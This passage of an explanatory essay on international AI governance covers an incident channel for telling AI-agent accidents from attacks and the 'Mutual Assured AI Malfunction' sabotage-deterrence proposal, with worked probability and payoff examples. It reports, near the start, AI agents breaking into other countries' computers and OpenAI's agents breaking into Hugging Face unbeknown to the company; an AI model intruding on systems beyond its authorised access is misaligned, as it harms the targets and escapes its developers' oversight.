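The incident channel deals with the narrower problem of telling accidents from attacks when an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in the other. A denial after the victim has complained is almost no evidence of an accident, since an attacker would deny it too. A report made before the victim complains is stronger evidence. Suppose the victim initially thinks an accident is 70% likely, and that a country would report 80% of its accidents before any complaint but only 10% of its attacks, to disguise them as accidents. After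 an early report, the chance that it was an accident rises to about 95%.

The channel works only if a government knows what its own companies' systems have done, and even OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The channel would work better if both countries required developers to monitor their systems closely and report incidents quickly.

### Threatening sabotage

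Some researchers doubt that talks or treaties can restrain a state that expects to win. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to gain a decisive advantage through AI. They might begin with spying and covert interference, then move to cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them. The three argue that states already have the means and motive, so the threat exists whether or not anyone declares it.

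Deterrence is attractive mainly because it doesn't need the holdout's consent or anyone's trust. It also makes trying to be first less rewarding, but the threat has to be either very reliable or very damaging to the state that ignores it. In the example with a 5% risk of catastrophe, a state that builds alone expects to gain 50. If its rival has a 60% chance of stopping the project before it is finished, the state still expects to gain 20, since a ruined project brings neither victory nor catastrophe. Sabotage then deters the state only if a ruined project also leaves it more than 33 worse off. If the rival has a 90% chance of stopping the project, a loss of 6 is enough.

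Sabotage also depends on knowing when to strike. If superintelligence came from steady improvements to commercial products, a possibility that Katzke and Futerman raise, there might be no obvious moment at which a project became intolerable. A state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its work or spread it over many sites, which would make an agreed slowdown harder to verify.

A state can carry out sabotage alone, so deterrence that relies on it is exposed to the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five states are each able to sabotage a harmless project, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a bid for dominance. If their errors are independent, there is a 22.6% chance that at least one attacks. The victim might take the attack as the start of a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres away from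 cities. Those measures could limit the damage from a mistaken attack, but would not stop the most alarmed state from attacking when the others would not.
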